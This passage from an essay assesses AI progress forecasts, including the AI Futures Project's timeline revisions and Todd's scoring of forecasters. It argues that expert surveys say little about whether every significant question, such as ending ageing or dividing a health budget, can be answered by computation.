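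The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they moved the dates much earlier. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts so often, but the frequent changes also mean that nobody should treat the latest number as settled.

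Todd's results are a good reason to expect faster progress than the typical forecaster does, at least on the measures he scored, which are mainly test scores, company revenue and how much people use AI. Many of the errors came from the same doubt about whether the faster trend would last, so they aren't independent failures. A forecaster who now assumes the trend will continue could be just as wrong in the other direction if it slows.

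Most forecasters also predicted that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. People therefore underestimated what AI could do but not how quickly it would change the economy. The promise to end ageing depends on AI's effects in the world, and 18 months is far too short to test a forecast about human lifespan.

### What the surveys do not ask

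Even if experts agreed perfectly on dates, their agreement would be little evidence for or against the computability premise, because the survey questions compare machines with people. A researcher can expect machines to do every task better than human workers by 2047 and still believe that neither will be able to answer some important questions. For example, if nobody can rank two careers because neither is better, a machine can outperform a careers adviser without ranking them.

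The question about an intelligence explosion comes closer to the premise because it concerns technological progress as a whole, but it is about the speed of that progress. Research could become ten times faster and still leave some problems unsolved, and participants who thought the argument correct didn't have to say which ones.

The 2024 question about a famous mathematical problem did specify the kind of question that machines would have to answer. The researchers' median date implied that AI would eventually succeed, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis much sooner than that date. This is a good reason to take later doubts about mathematics less seriously, but it is a poor guide to questions of value or problems that require decades of trials.

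AI researchers also have no special authority on some of the questions in dispute. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify them to judge whether an uploaded copy of a person would be conscious or would be the same person. Philosophers and neuroscientists know more of the relevant arguments and evidence. A majority view among them would deserve some weight, but less than a majority view among engineers on whether a bridge will stand, because engineers have been able to check such judgments against bridges that fell. To survey experts directly on the premise that all significant questions are computable, researchers would have to name particular questions, such as how to stop ageing or how to divide a health budget, and ask whether any amount of computing could answer them without new experiments or a choice of values.
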